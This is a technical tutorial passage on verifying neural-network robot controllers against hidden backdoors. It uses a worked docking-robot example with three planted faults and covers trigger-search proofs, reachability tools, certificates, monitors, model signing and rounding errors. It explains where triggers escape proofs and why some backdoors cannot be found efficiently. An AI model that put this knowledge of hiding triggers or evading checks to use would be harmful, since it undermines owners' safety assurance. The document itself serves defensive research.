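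### Choosing the inputs and the limit

Many of the contest's questions are about robustness. The verifier takes one known input, such as a photo of a truck, and proves that no small change to it alters the answer. Such proofs don't rule out a trigger far from that input. In the example, a proof for all positions within 5 cm of 300 succeeds even though the band at 340 is still there.

Proving robustness around more sample points can still leave almost all possible inputs unverified. Suppose an engineer proves robustness around each of the 100,000 recorded states that Younesi and colleagues used for training, and each proof covers 1% of the range of every input. With five inputs, one proof covers $0.01^5$, or one ten-billionth, of all possible inputs. Together the proofs cover at most 0.001%. The set of inputs to verify should therefore be based on everywhere the robot can go, including places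 it hasn't been.

For the docking robot, a good input region is a strip of floor leading to the dock. On a straight approach along the $x$ direction, a healthy controller drives at $0.2\,(350 - x)$ cm per second. The engineer can use the verifier to try to prove that the commanded speed stays within 1 cm per second of this value for every $x$ between 150 and 350 and small ranges of sideways position and heading. This checks the controller residual from earlier in advance for every input in the region, instead of at each step. LinearizeNN uses properties of this form for a taxiing aircraft, with a linear formula plus a margin as the limit.

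On this strip, faults A and B break the limit at the edge of the trigger zone, where the healthy speed is 2 cm per second but the altered controller commands 0 under fault A and 20 under fault B. Fault C breaks it unless the wrong goal is within 5 cm of the dock. An owner without a reference controller can still detect fault B using the looser limit of 8 cm per second within 30 cm of the dock.

The proof applies only to the inputs in the set. A proof for a single goal wouldn't rule out a trigger that also depends on the goal, so the engineer has to repeat the proof for all 100 goals or include the goal's coordinates as ranges. She also has to cover the other directions of approach. Because the proof is about commands, showing that the robot reaches the dock requires another proof that includes the robot's motion.

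### Proving that no trigger exists

The owner of an image classifier usually can't write down the correct answer for every image. In 2022, two groups therefore tried instead to prove that no single patch of pixels makes the network give the same wrong answer for many different images.

In *VPN*, Sun, Usman and colleagues assume a patch with the same size, content and position in every image. They call a network poisoned if one such patch makes it give the same target answer for all but at most $k$ images in a test set. Their program takes one image at a time and uses a verifier to check, for every position and target answer, whether any pixel values in the patch would produce that answer. If none would for any position or target, the image is immune. Once the program finds $k + 1$ immune images, it can stop, because no patch can meet the definition. With 1,000 test images and 50 permitted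 exceptions, 51 immune images are enough.

When the verifier finds pixel values that work for one image, the program tries them on the others. If they fail there, the program excludes those exact values and runs the verifier again. This loop could run for a very long time, so the program has a time limit. As written, it treats a search that ran out of time like one that found no possible values. The verdict "poisoning free" is therefore a proof only if no search timed out, and only for the chosen test images.

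Sun and colleagues searched for triggers in networks they had poisoned themselves. The search took about 85 minutes for a traffic-sign classifier with 139,515 weights. The patch they found changed the classifier's answer to "turn right" for more than 30% of the test images. For larger networks, they suggest training a small network on the same data and checking that instead. A buyer rarely has the training data, and checking the small network would not detect changes the supplier made to the large one after training.

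Pham and Sun's *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks* (2022) also assumes a patch of known size at the same place in every image, but adds a statistical argument that extends the result beyond a fixed test set. Their program picks $K$ random images and tries to prove that no single patch fools all of them. If some patch fooled a share $\theta$ of all images, it would fool all $K$ with probability about $\theta^K$. For $\theta = 90\%$ and $K = 5$, that is 59%, so the proof could succeed for at most 41% of the groups. If it succeeds clearly more often, such a patch is very unlikely to exist. For one small network and one target answer, 95 groups were enough.

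The experiments tested patches of 3 by 3 pixels on networks that recognise handwritten digits. In a first test with 51 networks and ten target answers each, the program proved for 455 of the 510 combinations that no patch makes the network give the target answer on all of the first 100 test images (leaving out those that the network already misread or that already had the target answer). This is a weak guarantee, because a patch that works on 99% of images would fail on at least one of 100 about 63% of the time, so it could easily exist in a network that passed.

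The statistical test is more informative but much slower. Pham and Sun ran it on six of the smaller networks. With $\theta = 90\%$ and $K = 5$, it cleared three of them for all ten target answers and a fourth for nine. This took between half an hour and eight hours per target answer on average, although the largest of the four networks have only about 50,000 weights (calculated from their layer sizes). Lowering $\theta$ to 80% led to more timeouts. A robot's owner would want a much lower $\theta$, since a trigger that works half the time can still injure someone.

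In one network that nobody had tampered with, the program found two patches that worked on at least 80% of images. These seem to be the "natural Trojans" that Reese and colleagues describe. The program also searched for triggers in 45 deliberately poisoned networks. The backdoor worked well enough to test in 33 of them, and the program found the trigger in all 33.

The main obstacle to using these proofs on a robot is that they assume the trigger is a fixed patch, whereas an object on a table changes position and size in the image whenever the camera moves. Pham and Sun exclude triggers that vary freely from image to image, and point out that proving that no such trigger exists would be much harder. The number of possible positions is also a problem, since a 3 by 3 patch fits in 676 places in a digit image of 28 by 28 pixels, but in 49,284 places in a camera image of 224 by 224 pixels.

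### Why camera images are difficult

For a controller that takes in positions and headings, the possible inputs are easy to state as a few ranges. A camera image also has a range for every pixel, but almost every combination of pixel values is meaningless noise. A proof over all combinations would probably fail because of images that no camera will ever produce. The engineer needs to limit the proof to realistic images, but nobody can write a formula that defines every possible image of a corridor, with any people, shadows and furniture in it.

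The correct output is equally hard to define. "Stop if a person is ahead" isn't a condition on pixel values, and a program that could reliably detect the person from the pixels would be another neural network that needs checking.

Researchers therefore prove statements about very small sets of images. MetaRoom, another of the 2025 benchmarks, tests whether a network still recognises an object when an indoor camera moves slightly, typically by a hundredth of a millimetre or 0.00025 degrees. α,β-CROWN settled 99 of the 100 cases, but a moving robot moves beyond such a range almost immediately.

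Another approach replaces the camera with a second network that generates images. In LinearizeNN, this generator takes the aircraft's sideways position and heading, plus two numbers representing changes in the surroundings, and produces the image the camera would capture, which the controller uses to steer. The verifier treats the two networks as one network with four inputs, so the set of inputs is again easy to specify. In a similar benchmark, a generator draws a vehicle at a given distance and a second network estimates that distance. In 2025, three verifiers resolved all 21 questions about it.

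Such a proof covers only the images the generator can produce. It could expose a fault that depends on the robot's position, because the position is one of the generator's inputs. But if the trigger is an unusual object that the generator cannot produce, the proof does not cover any image containing it. Size is a further barrier for vision-language-action models. OpenVLA has about seven billion weights, some 50 times as many as VGGNet-16.

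### Backdoors that no efficient search can find

Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors can't be found efficiently. Inspecting a finished network may therefore miss a backdoor, but proving that the network's output stays within a limit doesn't require finding one. If a proof shows that the commanded speed near the dock never exceeds 8 cm per second, no backdoor in the network can make it exceed that limit.

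The theorem does imply that a fast, sound verifier will sometimes fail to prove the limit even for a healthy network. Suppose a network has such a backdoor and breaks the limit when the trigger is present. No sound verifier can prove the limit for that network. If a fast one could prove it for the healthy version, the difference between the two results would reveal the backdoor, which the theorem rules out.

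An owner can still protect herself by rejecting any network for which the verifier returns "unknown" or times out. Some safe networks will fail this test, so she should ask for one that is easy to verify. Some training methods make networks easier to verify, and one of the contest's benchmarks compares networks trained with and without them. The supplier then has to deliver a network that the owner's verifier can prove safe, and the owner can reject a network without showing that anything is wrong with it.

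## Proving the safety of the whole control loop

A limit on the network's output doesn't prove that the robot is safe, because the same command can be harmless in one state and harmful in another. Suppose a verifier has proved that the network never commands the docking robot to move faster than 8 cm per second near the dock. At 10 cm from the dock, a command of 6 cm per second moves the robot 1.2 cm before the next command, which does no harm. At 0.5 cm, the same command drives it 0.7 cm past the docking point. The limit also doesn't prove that the robot ever arrives, since a network that always commands zero speed also satisfies it.

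A closed-loop proof covers the network and the robot's physics together. Engineers mainly use two methods. Reachability analysis computes everywhere the robot could go from a given set of starting states. A certificate is a function of the robot's state that proves a safety property without computing where the robot goes.

### Following a set of states

For reachability analysis, the verifier needs the network's weights, a model of the physics, a set of starting states, a set of unsafe states and a horizon, which is the length of time the proof should cover. It then repeats these steps for each control period:

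1. Bound the commands that the network can give for any state in the current set, using the methods from the previous section.
2. Compute all the motions that these states and commands allow over one period.
3. Enclose the resulting states in a simple shape, such as a box. The shape has to contain all of them and may contain others.
4. Check whether the enclosure touches the unsafe set. If it doesn't, it becomes the current set for the next period.

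If no enclosure touches the unsafe set before the horizon, every run from the starting set is safe until then. For a progress property, the verifier checks whether an enclosure lies entirely inside the goal.

A real robot keeps moving between commands, so a proof in continuous time has to enclose its whole motion from one command to the next. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning with Certified Neural Dynamics* (2026) describes a method that first bounds the network's command and then encloses the motion while that command stays constant. An analysis done before the robot is in use can take hours, whereas the Turtlebot's filter had to finish a similar one every 0.2 seconds.

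Suppose the docking robot is between 8 and 10 cm from the dock. A healthy network commands 0.2 per second times the distance, so the speed is between 1.6 and 2.0 cm per second, and the robot covers between 0.32 and 0.40 cm in one step. A verifier that treats distance and speed as independent subtracts the longest travel from the shortest distance, and the shortest travel from the longest distance:

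$$[8 - 0.40,\; 10 - 0.32] = [7.6,\; 9.68].$$

This set is 2.08 cm wide, slightly wider than the 2 cm starting set. To reach 7.6 cm, the robot would have to be 8 cm away and drive at the speed meant for 10 cm. If the verifier tracks how speed depends on distance, the new distance is $d - 0.04\,d = 0.96\,d$, and the set is $[7.68, 9.6]$, which is 1.92 cm wide and therefore narrower than the starting set.

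The first method widens the set by 4% at every step, while the true set narrows by 4%, so the difference compounds. After 5 seconds the first method gives $[0.58, 5.91]$, while the true set is $[2.88, 3.60]$. After 5.6 seconds the lower end drops below zero, and the verifier can no longer rule out that the robot drives past the dock. The proof fails because the enclosures contain extra states, called over-approximation, and not because of a fault in the robot.

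### Keeping the sets tight

Splitting the starting set reduces the over-approximation, because distance and speed can't be mismatched by much within a narrow piece. With 20 pieces of 0.1 cm, the first method still can't prove that the robot gets within 1 cm of the dock, but with 200 pieces it can. Splitting alone quickly requires a lot of computation, though. Dividing each of four state variables into 200 intervals would produce 1.6 billion pieces.

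Zonotopes keep the dependence instead. The verifier writes the distance as $9 + e$, where $e$ can be anything from $-1$ to 1, and the speed as $1.8 + 0.2e$. Because both contain the same $e$, the new distance is

$$9 + e - 0.2\,(1.8 + 0.2e) = 8.64 + 0.96e,$$

which is exactly $[7.68, 9.6]$. In several dimensions, a zonotope is a centre plus a number of such terms, which the state variables share. Unlike an ordinary box, it can be tilted. This helps when the robot turns, because the smallest upright box around a square that has turned by 45 degrees has twice the square's area. A verifier that uses upright boxes can add some of this error at every step of a turn.

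Taylor models handle curved functions by describing the state as a polynomial in the starting values, plus an interval that covers the error. For example, a robot's forward motion depends on the cosine of its heading $\theta$. For headings within 0.1 radians of straight ahead, $1 - \theta^2/2$ differs from $\cos\theta$ by less than 0.000005, so the verifier can calculate with the polynomial and add this error to the interval. The polynomial preserves the dependence between the state variables.

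A sudden fault shows up in these sets even if nobody knows its trigger. Suppose the robot is between 9 and 11 cm from the dock and fault B begins at 10 cm. States within 10 cm, the trigger zone, move to between 5.4 and 6 cm, while states farther out move to between 9.6 and 10.56 cm. The enclosure has to cover both groups, which raises the bound on the speed to at least 20 cm per second, so a proof of the 8 cm per second limit fails. This happens only if the set passes through the trigger zone, so a proof for one route does not cover a trigger on another.

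### What current tools can prove

ARCH-COMP is a friendly annual competition for tools that verify whole control systems. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of four tools on 12 benchmark systems with neural controllers, all run on the same hardware. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the robot's motion, and CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which also allow products of the terms. The table gives the time each of these tools needed for a proof. Its neuron counts include only the hidden layers.

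| Task | State variables | Neurons | Horizon | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the car ahead | 6 | 100 | 5 s | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.5 s |
| Steer a simple car to a goal | 4 | 500 | 10 s | 8.0 s | 10.5 s | 7.1 s |
| Drive around an obstacle to a goal, ordinary training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 412 s | 135 s | not proved |
| The same task, robust training | 4 | 128 | 6 s | 2.3 s | 22 s | 7.6 s |
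| Keep a rotating body out of an unsafe set | 6 | 192 | 3 s | 5.2 s | 3.2 s | 7.2 s |
| Bring a quadrotor to a set height | 12 | 192 | 5 s | 33 s | 3,466 s | not proved |
| Keep a docking spacecraft below its speed limit | 4 | 512 | 40 s | not proved | no result | not proved |

The fourth tool, immrax, assumes that the network adjusts its command continuously instead of once per period, so its results aren't directly comparable.

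The two networks for the obstacle task are the same size, but the developers trained one robustly, using whole sets of states instead of single states. CORA verified that network about 180 times faster than the other. An owner can therefore realistically ask her supplier for a network that is easy to verify.

The spacecraft's speed limit resembles a sensible rule for the docking robot, because the permitted speed falls as the craft approaches. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the failure to prove this rule to its nonlinear form. The network has about 68,000 weights (calculated from its layer sizes), not far below the 100,000 in Younesi and colleagues' docking controller. None of the competition's networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so closed-loop proofs handle far smaller networks than proofs about a network on its own.

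For a defender against backdoors, the size of the starting set matters as much as the size of the network. The car in the second row starts in an area of 0.05 by 0.05, with its heading known to within 0.01 radians. If the units are metres, covering the docking robot's floor in pieces of that size would take about 4 million proofs for a single goal, or about a year of computing at 8 seconds each. A smooth controller may allow larger pieces, and many computers can share the work, but the published times cover only a small part of it.

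*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, a newer tool designed to combine the strengths of network verifiers and reachability tools. CLIPPER treats the network and the physics over all time steps as one large calculation. It first computes a box for each step, ignoring the dependence between steps. If that isn't precise enough, it bounds later states with linear functions of the starting state. It can also split the set of states partway through a run, which produced a final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting set into the same number of pieces.

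Akinwande and colleagues ran their own comparison of CLIPPER and CORA on discrete-time versions of the ARCH-COMP tasks. CLIPPER proved six of the eight properties that hold, and CORA proved five. Neither tool could prove the quadrotor or spacecraft property. CLIPPER was slower on tasks where the robot turns, probably because it encloses states in axis-aligned boxes.

### A robot that steers by laser

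The networks in these benchmarks receive the state directly, but a real robot often has only sensor readings. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems* (Sun, Khedr and Shoukry, 2018) was an early attempt to include a sensor in the proof. Its network turns LiDAR readings into commands for a simulated robot. LiDAR is a scanner that measures the distance to the nearest obstacle along many laser beams.

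The method divides the floor into regions in which each beam always hits the same edge of the same obstacle. Within a region, the readings change linearly with the robot's position. For example, if a beam points straight at a wall at $x = 400$, the reading is $400 - x$. At the border of the region, the beam passes a corner and the reading may jump.

A solver then checks, for every pair of regions, whether the network could drive the robot from one to the other in a single step. The program works backwards from the regions that contain obstacles, as it does for a shield, and marks every region from which the robot could eventually reach them. A robot that starts anywhere in the remaining regions stays safe indefinitely.

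Dividing the floor into 142,487 regions took only 87 seconds, with 298 beams and obstacles with 12 corners in total. Analysing the network was much slower. In one region, finding every possible on-off combination took 5.7 seconds for a network with 32 neurons in three layers, but three and a half hours for one with 62. A network with a single layer of 702 neurons took about two and a half hours.

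The proof assumes that the robot keeps a fixed heading, that its physics are linear, that the laser readings are exact and that the map shows every obstacle. The last assumption matters most for a backdoor, because if the trigger is a box that isn't on the map, it produces readings that the proof doesn't cover. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry left uncertain laser readings for future work.

### Certificates for safety and progress

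A reachability proof usually covers only a finite time horizon, but a certificate can cover unlimited time. *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring* (Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, 2024) sets out the conditions for the two most common types of certificate.

A barrier function $B(x)$ proves a safety property. It has to meet three conditions, where $\dot B$ is the rate at which $B$ changes as the robot moves under its controller:

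- $B(x) \ge 0$ in every starting state.
- $B(x) < 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $\dot B(x) + B(x) \ge 0$ wherever $B(x) \ge 0$.

The third condition is the inequality that the safety filters described earlier enforce, by changing commands, to keep the robot in safe states. Here the verifier instead proves that the network's own commands already satisfy it.

A Lyapunov function $V(x)$ proves progress towards a goal:

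- $V(x) = 0$ at the goal.
- $V(x) > 0$ everywhere else.
- $\dot V(x) < 0$ everywhere except at the goal.

$V$ works like the height of a bowl with the goal at the bottom. If the robot always moves downhill, it can't come to rest anywhere else.

For the docking robot, both functions can simply be the distance $d$, if the unsafe states are those past the dock, where $d$ is negative. The robot's speed $v$ reduces the distance, so $\dot B = \dot V = -v$. The table gives the values for each fault:

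| Controller and distance | $\dot B + B$ (must be at least 0) | $\dot V$ (must be below 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Healthy, 10 cm | 8 | −2 |
| Fault A (stopped), 10 cm | 10 | 0, fails |
| Fault B (ten times the speed), 10 cm | −10, fails | −20 |
| Fault C (parked at the wrong place), 150 cm | 150 | 0, fails |

The robot with fault A satisfies the barrier condition by a wider margin than the healthy robot does, but it breaks the Lyapunov condition because the distance no longer decreases. An owner who proves only safety would therefore accept a robot that never docks.

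Fault B easily satisfies the Lyapunov condition but breaks the barrier condition. In the idealised arithmetic it never passes the dock, and a looser barrier condition, $\dot B + 3B \ge 0$, would accept it because the left-hand side is 10. So a controller that fails one certificate may still satisfy another.

The Lyapunov conditions guarantee that the robot approaches the goal, but not that it gets there by a deadline. To guarantee a deadline, the engineer can require $V$ to shrink by at least a fixed share $\kappa$ at every step. A healthy docking robot shrinks its distance by 4% per step, so $\kappa = 3\%$ leaves a little room for error. A robot that starts 200 cm away then gets within 1 cm of the dock in at most 174 steps, or about 35 seconds, which meets the 40-second rule.

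### Checking a learned certificate

For a robot with complicated physics, nobody may be able to guess a suitable function. Researchers therefore train a second network as the certificate, often together with the controller. Training penalises the networks whenever a sampled state breaks one of the conditions. This makes violations rarer but leaves the states between the samples unchecked, so a verifier has to check the whole region afterwards. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger cite methods from as early as 2018 for learning and verifying neural Lyapunov functions.

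Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain how to do this with α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the contest described in the previous section. The engineer combines the controller $\pi$, the physics $f$ and the certificate $V$ into one function:

$$F(x) = V(x) - V(f(x, \pi(x))).$$

$F$ is the amount by which $V$ falls in one step, and the verifier tries to prove that $F$ is positive throughout a box of states. It uses branch and bound, which splits the problem into pieces, and processes tens of thousands of them at once on a graphics processor. It returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". If it finds a violation, the developers can add it to the training data, retrain both networks and check again.

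The condition needs a small tolerance, because $V$ can't fall any further at the goal. If the condition only limited the rise in $V$ to less than a millionth per step, it would miss fault A, because a stopped robot's $V$ doesn't rise at all. The example code by Li, Zhong and colleagues avoids this by also requiring $V$ to shrink by 10% per step. With $\kappa = 3\%$ and the same tolerance, the docking robot could stop only within about 0.00003 cm of the dock.

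The engineer also has to make sure that the robot stays in the region she checked. If the region contains every state with $V$ below some value, such as a circle of floor around the dock, a robot that starts inside the circle can't leave it, because $V$ keeps falling.

The owner can accept a certificate trained by a supplier she doesn't trust, provided that she chooses the goal, the unsafe states and the physics model herself and runs the verifier on the exact network that will steer the robot. However, the networks in the 2025 contest's benchmark of safety certificates were all much smaller than the docking controller.

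### Using violations to repair the controller

When nobody has a model of the robot's physics, a verifier can't check a certificate, but a monitor can still test it during operation. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger, whose work appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2025, estimate the rate of change from two successive measurements:

$$\dot B \approx \frac{B(x_{n+1}) - B(x_n)}{t_{n+1} - t_n}.$$

Under fault B, the docking robot's distance drops from 10 to 6 cm in 0.2 seconds. The estimate of $\dot B$ is −20, so $\dot B + B$ is −10 and the monitor issues a warning after one step.

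The certificate is even more useful for fault A. A monitor with the 40-second rule could detect this fault only at the deadline, but a Lyapunov function should fall at every step, so a stopped robot breaks the condition within 0.2 seconds. With noisy measurements, the monitor would need to add up several small violations before raising an alarm, as the CUSUM test does. A second monitor by Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger estimates how much time remains before a safety violation and warns if that time is too short.

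The states that cause warnings become new training data. The developers retrain the controller and the certificate, then rerun the monitor, repeating both steps until it finds no more violations. This process raised the share of safe runs in tests on two control tasks, but it doesn't prove that the repaired controller is safe, because the monitor checks only the states that the robot visits.

As with TMT's repair, the retraining doesn't target a trigger that never fired, and the final round without warnings would then look like success.

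### How to read a failed proof

A failed proof may mean that the controller has a hidden fault, or only that the bounds are too loose. The ARCH-COMP results include both cases. One task was to check whether a controller keeps a double pendulum, two rods joined end to end, within set limits. For one of the two controllers tested, CORA returned "unknown" after 5.6 seconds because its bounds were too loose. CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 225 pieces and proved the property in 67 seconds, and JuliaReach proved it in 14 minutes.

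The other controller, which had tighter limits, does break them. JuliaReach confirmed in 0.4 seconds that the pendulum leaves the permitted range when both rods start at the highest permitted angles and speeds. This counterexample disproves the claim that all runs of the model are safe.

An ordinary simulation can contain numerical errors, so CORA checks a suspected counterexample by computing the reachable set for that single run. The owner can then try to reproduce the counterexample on the robot, at a safe distance and with nothing fragile nearby. A counterexample doesn't show that someone planted the fault, and the double pendulum's developers had no reason to plant one.

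If no counterexample turns up, the engineer can split the unproved pieces further and check whether the bounds tighten. In the docking example, treating distance and speed as independent adds 0.16 cm to the width of a set that starts 2 cm wide, but only 0.08 cm if it starts 1 cm wide. Splitting usually tightens loose bounds in this way, but it doesn't help with a sudden fault, because any piece that crosses the edge of the trigger zone contains speeds of both 2 and 20 cm per second, however narrow the piece is. If the region where the proof fails shrinks to one small area and then persists, that area is therefore a good place to search for a counterexample.

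Verifiers leave some cases undecided. Simulations of the spacecraft looked safe, but CORA's enclosures grew too large to be useful, and JuliaReach completed a proof only after the range of starting speeds was halved. As with proofs about the network alone, an owner who suspects sabotage should treat "unknown" as a failure. She can still use a partial proof by starting the robot only from the parts of the starting region that the verifier has cleared.

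### What the proof assumes about the robot

A proof applies to a model of the system, and a small change to the model can reverse the result. In one ARCH-COMP task, a network has to bring a pendulum's angle below 1 radian within half a second and keep it between 0 and 1 for another half second. CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach proved this for a network that gives a new command every 0.05 seconds. In the model used by immrax, where the command changes continuously, the angle can take too long to fall below 1 radian. Akinwande and colleagues found that the property also fails when the model treats the motion as a series of discrete steps.

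Another task models a pilot as well as the network, which advises the pilot to climb or descend to avoid a collision. For one initial vertical speed, CORA and CROWN-Reach proved that the aircraft stay apart if the pilot always responds with a medium acceleration. The aircraft come too close if the pilot always chooses the worst acceleration that the rules allow.

The engineer can account for known errors by enlarging the sets. Suppose the docking robot's wheels slip, so it covers between 80% and 100% of the commanded distance. From $[8, 10]$, it can then reach $[7.68, 9.68]$ instead of $[7.68, 9.6]$. The proof becomes harder but covers any slip within that range.

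Sensor errors affect the network's input. If the distance reading can be wrong by 0.5 cm, a healthy robot may settle up to 0.5 cm from the dock, which still meets a 1 cm tolerance, but an error of 1.5 cm could put it outside that tolerance. A wrong reading can also set off a trigger early, since a robot 10.4 cm from the dock may appear to be at 9.9 cm, inside the zone. The verifier therefore has to bound the network's commands for every reading the sensor could give, not only for the true position.

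## Running the defences together on a real robot

A proof about a network applies to one set of weights. If someone later swaps the file, or an update changes a single weight, the robot runs a network that nobody has verified. An owner who combines several defences therefore has to start by making sure the robot is running the network she verified.

### Tying the proof to one file

The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, a short number that a program computes from a file. Changing one weight changes the hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. The publisher signs the hash with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since.

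Model signing is recent but ready to use. OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, has published a standard signature format for models. NVIDIA signs models just before publishing them in its catalogue, and users can check them with its public certificate. The tool in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* has one command for signing and another for verifying. A Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF recommends signing a model when it is trained and verifying it at every use. For a robot, that means verifying the model at every start as well as after the download.

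The supplier's signature doesn't help if the supplier altered the network before signing it, so the owner should add her own. Once a verifier has proved that the network obeys the speed limit, she can sign the network's hash together with the property, the range of inputs the proof covers and the verifier's version, and set the robot to load only files with her signature. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) similarly treats model signing as a step towards tamper-proof records about models.

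Her signature should also cover the code around the network. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, point out that a proof about a network does not cover the program that prepares its inputs. Suppose the docking network expects distances divided by 400. If an altered program divides them by 40 instead, the verified network receives inputs ten times too large and gives a command for the wrong position.

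Many computers check their software at start-up through secure boot. Code that nobody can change checks the signature of the next program before starting it, that program checks the one after, and so on up to the core of the operating system. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) notes that the network's weights load later and need a separate check.

Remote attestation lets a second computer check what software the robot has loaded. It typically relies on a trusted execution environment, a region of the processor that even the operating system can't read or change. The processor measures the loaded software and signs a report with a key that traces back to its manufacturer. A dispatch computer could then refuse to send a robot to the dock unless its report matches a list of approved software. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026),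 which applies the method outside robotics, warns that such evidence is only as trustworthy as the hardware, the manufacturer and the list. The report also describes the software at launch, so detecting a later change requires another check.

The docking controller's 100,000 weights take up about 0.4 megabytes. At 500 megabytes per second, the robot could hash them in under a millisecond and repeat the check as often as needed. OpenVLA's seven billion weights take up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes each, so hashing them would take 28 seconds. *AttestLLM* (2025) describes a check that needs less computation, for large language models that run on a user's device. A timer inside the protected region regularly triggers a check of a few layers, and the device resets if the check fails. A robot should brake before it resets, because otherwise it may be moving while no controller is running.

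### Proofs after an update

An updated network needs a new proof, but the verifier can reuse some of the work from the old one. Branch and bound, the method described earlier, leaves a record of how it split the problem. In *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023) remove the splits that helped little and start from the remaining record when verifying the updated network. In their small worked example, this reduces the number of times bounds are computed from nine to three. On average, reuse made verification 2.4 times faster for image classifiers and 3.8 times faster for the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, with a maximum speedup of 43 times.

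The verifier still computes every bound from the new weights and uses the old record only to suggest where to split, so a sabotaged update can't pass by relying on the previous network's proof. The method requires the same architecture, so if the supplier adds a layer, the owner has to start the proof from scratch. She can keep running the old network until the new proof is complete.

Sometimes the network stays the same but the question changes, for example when the owner moves the dock or lowers the speed limit. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses the contradictions that a verifier found while answering an earlier question, and gives conditions under which the reuse is sound. For instance, a combination of unit states that is impossible on the whole floor is also impossible on any part of it.

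### From the verified network to the running one

Even the correct file can behave differently on the robot than in the proof, because computers round numbers. The function $x/(1+|x|)$, which some networks use in their units, never decreases as $x$ increases. But with 32-bit floating-point numbers, raising $x$ from 15 to about 15.000003 lowers the result from 0.9375 to 0.93749994, as Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) show in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*.

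Rounding also makes $(a+b)+c$ differ slightly from $a+(b+c)$, so the output depends on the order of the calculations. Cordeiro and colleagues list several things that change this order, including parallel processors and software that automatically picks the fastest algorithm. The usual file format for networks doesn't record the order. Quantisation, which replaces the weights with coarser numbers such as 8-bit integers, changes the network further. If 8 bits cover speeds from 0 to 20 cm per second, neighbouring values are about 0.08 cm per second apart, and every layer adds its own rounding.

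Most verifiers ignore floating-point rounding. Murray (2026) reports in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* that α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and CORA all assume exact arithmetic. Researchers have shown that this is a security problem, because a network verified in exact arithmetic can still misbehave on a real computer.

A safety margin is the easiest remedy. If the running network must stay below 8 cm per second, the engineer can prove a limit of 7.5, which is enough as long as rounding never changes the output by more than 0.5. Rounding error is far smaller than that in ordinary networks, but an owner who distrusts her supplier can't assume hers is ordinary, so she needs a proven bound on the error.

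Murray's method computes such a bound for every input in the region it certifies and adds it to what the network must satisfy. It takes milliseconds per input and rarely loses much precision, although it lost noticeably more on one set of colour photos. The smallest network tested has 216,000 weights, about twice as many as the docking controller. However, the method proves that a classifier's answer is stable around a given input, so someone would have to adapt it to speed limits. It doesn't cover tanh units or special hardware, and it certified nothing with 16-bit numbers.

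For a quantised network, the engineer can verify the integer version directly. Integer addition gives the same total in any order, which removes one source of error. However, verifying the integer version requires different verifiers from those that won the competitions.

Verifying the program code would cover every detail, but the tools aren't ready. Manino and colleagues gave eight software verifiers 912 problems with known answers. On average, the tools were right on 11% of the problems, wrong on 3%, and reached no verdict on the rest. It is more practical to test on the robot's own computer, where the engineer can run many inputs through both versions, including those where the proof held by the smallest margin, and compare the outputs. She should also keep the choice of algorithms fixed wherever the software allows it. These tests can't prove that the versions always agree, but a safety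 filter still gives some protection because it checks the command that the machine actually produced.

### Proofs that a second program can check

A verifier may also be wrong, as with the false proofs in the 2025 competition. Some verifiers can output a proof that a smaller program can check. For a piece of the input range that contains no violation, the proof shows how to combine the known inequalities into an impossible one. In the earlier example, where the first unit can't be off while the second is on, the inequalities are $x \le 340$ and $x \ge 341$, which together give $0 \ge 1$.

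The checker confirms that the proof starts from the right question, then checks every part of the proof. According to *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022), if a rounding error led the verifier to a wrong answer, the check fails and the user receives a warning. *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification* (2024) presents a checker for the verifier Marabou with its own formal guarantees. This checker is slower because it uses exact arithmetic.

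Such proofs can be very large, and *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that writing them out forces verifiers to switch off some of their optimisations. In *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification*, Isac, Refaeli and colleagues (2025) removed unnecessary steps, which made the proofs 37–82% smaller and cut checking time by 30–88%, but made verification take 7–20% longer. A supplier could run the computationally heavy verification and deliver the proof with the network, so that the owner would only have to check it. But the proof applies to the network as stored in the file, not to the rounded arithmetic the robot performs, so the remedies for rounding are still needed.

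### Keeping the monitor out of reach

A monitor is useless if the controller's software can change the monitor's threshold. *Runtime-Assurance for AI* (de Niz, 2020), a slide deck from Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, puts it as "Verification only effective if protected!" The safest arrangement is to run the monitor and the safety filter on a separate processor and make that processor the only one connected to the motors.

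If the network and the filter have to share a computer, a hypervisor (a small program that runs beneath the operating system) can keep each out of the other's memory. De Niz puts the network in the untrusted part of the system and the filter in the hypervisor.

Memory protection can't stop a correct command from arriving too late, so De Niz adds a timer that the untrusted part can't alter. Suppose the motors need a command every 200 milliseconds and the trusted part needs at most 10 milliseconds to produce a safe one. If the network hasn't delivered a command after 190 milliseconds, the trusted part takes over. A network that stops sending commands then has no more effect than one that sends a bad command.

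The monitor also needs data that the supplier can't write:

- The goal should come directly from the operator's order, as the deadline rule requires.
- The position should come from a sensor that reports straight to the monitor, such as a ceiling camera. If the network's computer processes the camera images first, the monitor depends on the software it is supposed to check.
- The thresholds, calibration recordings and alarm log should be in storage that only the owner can change.

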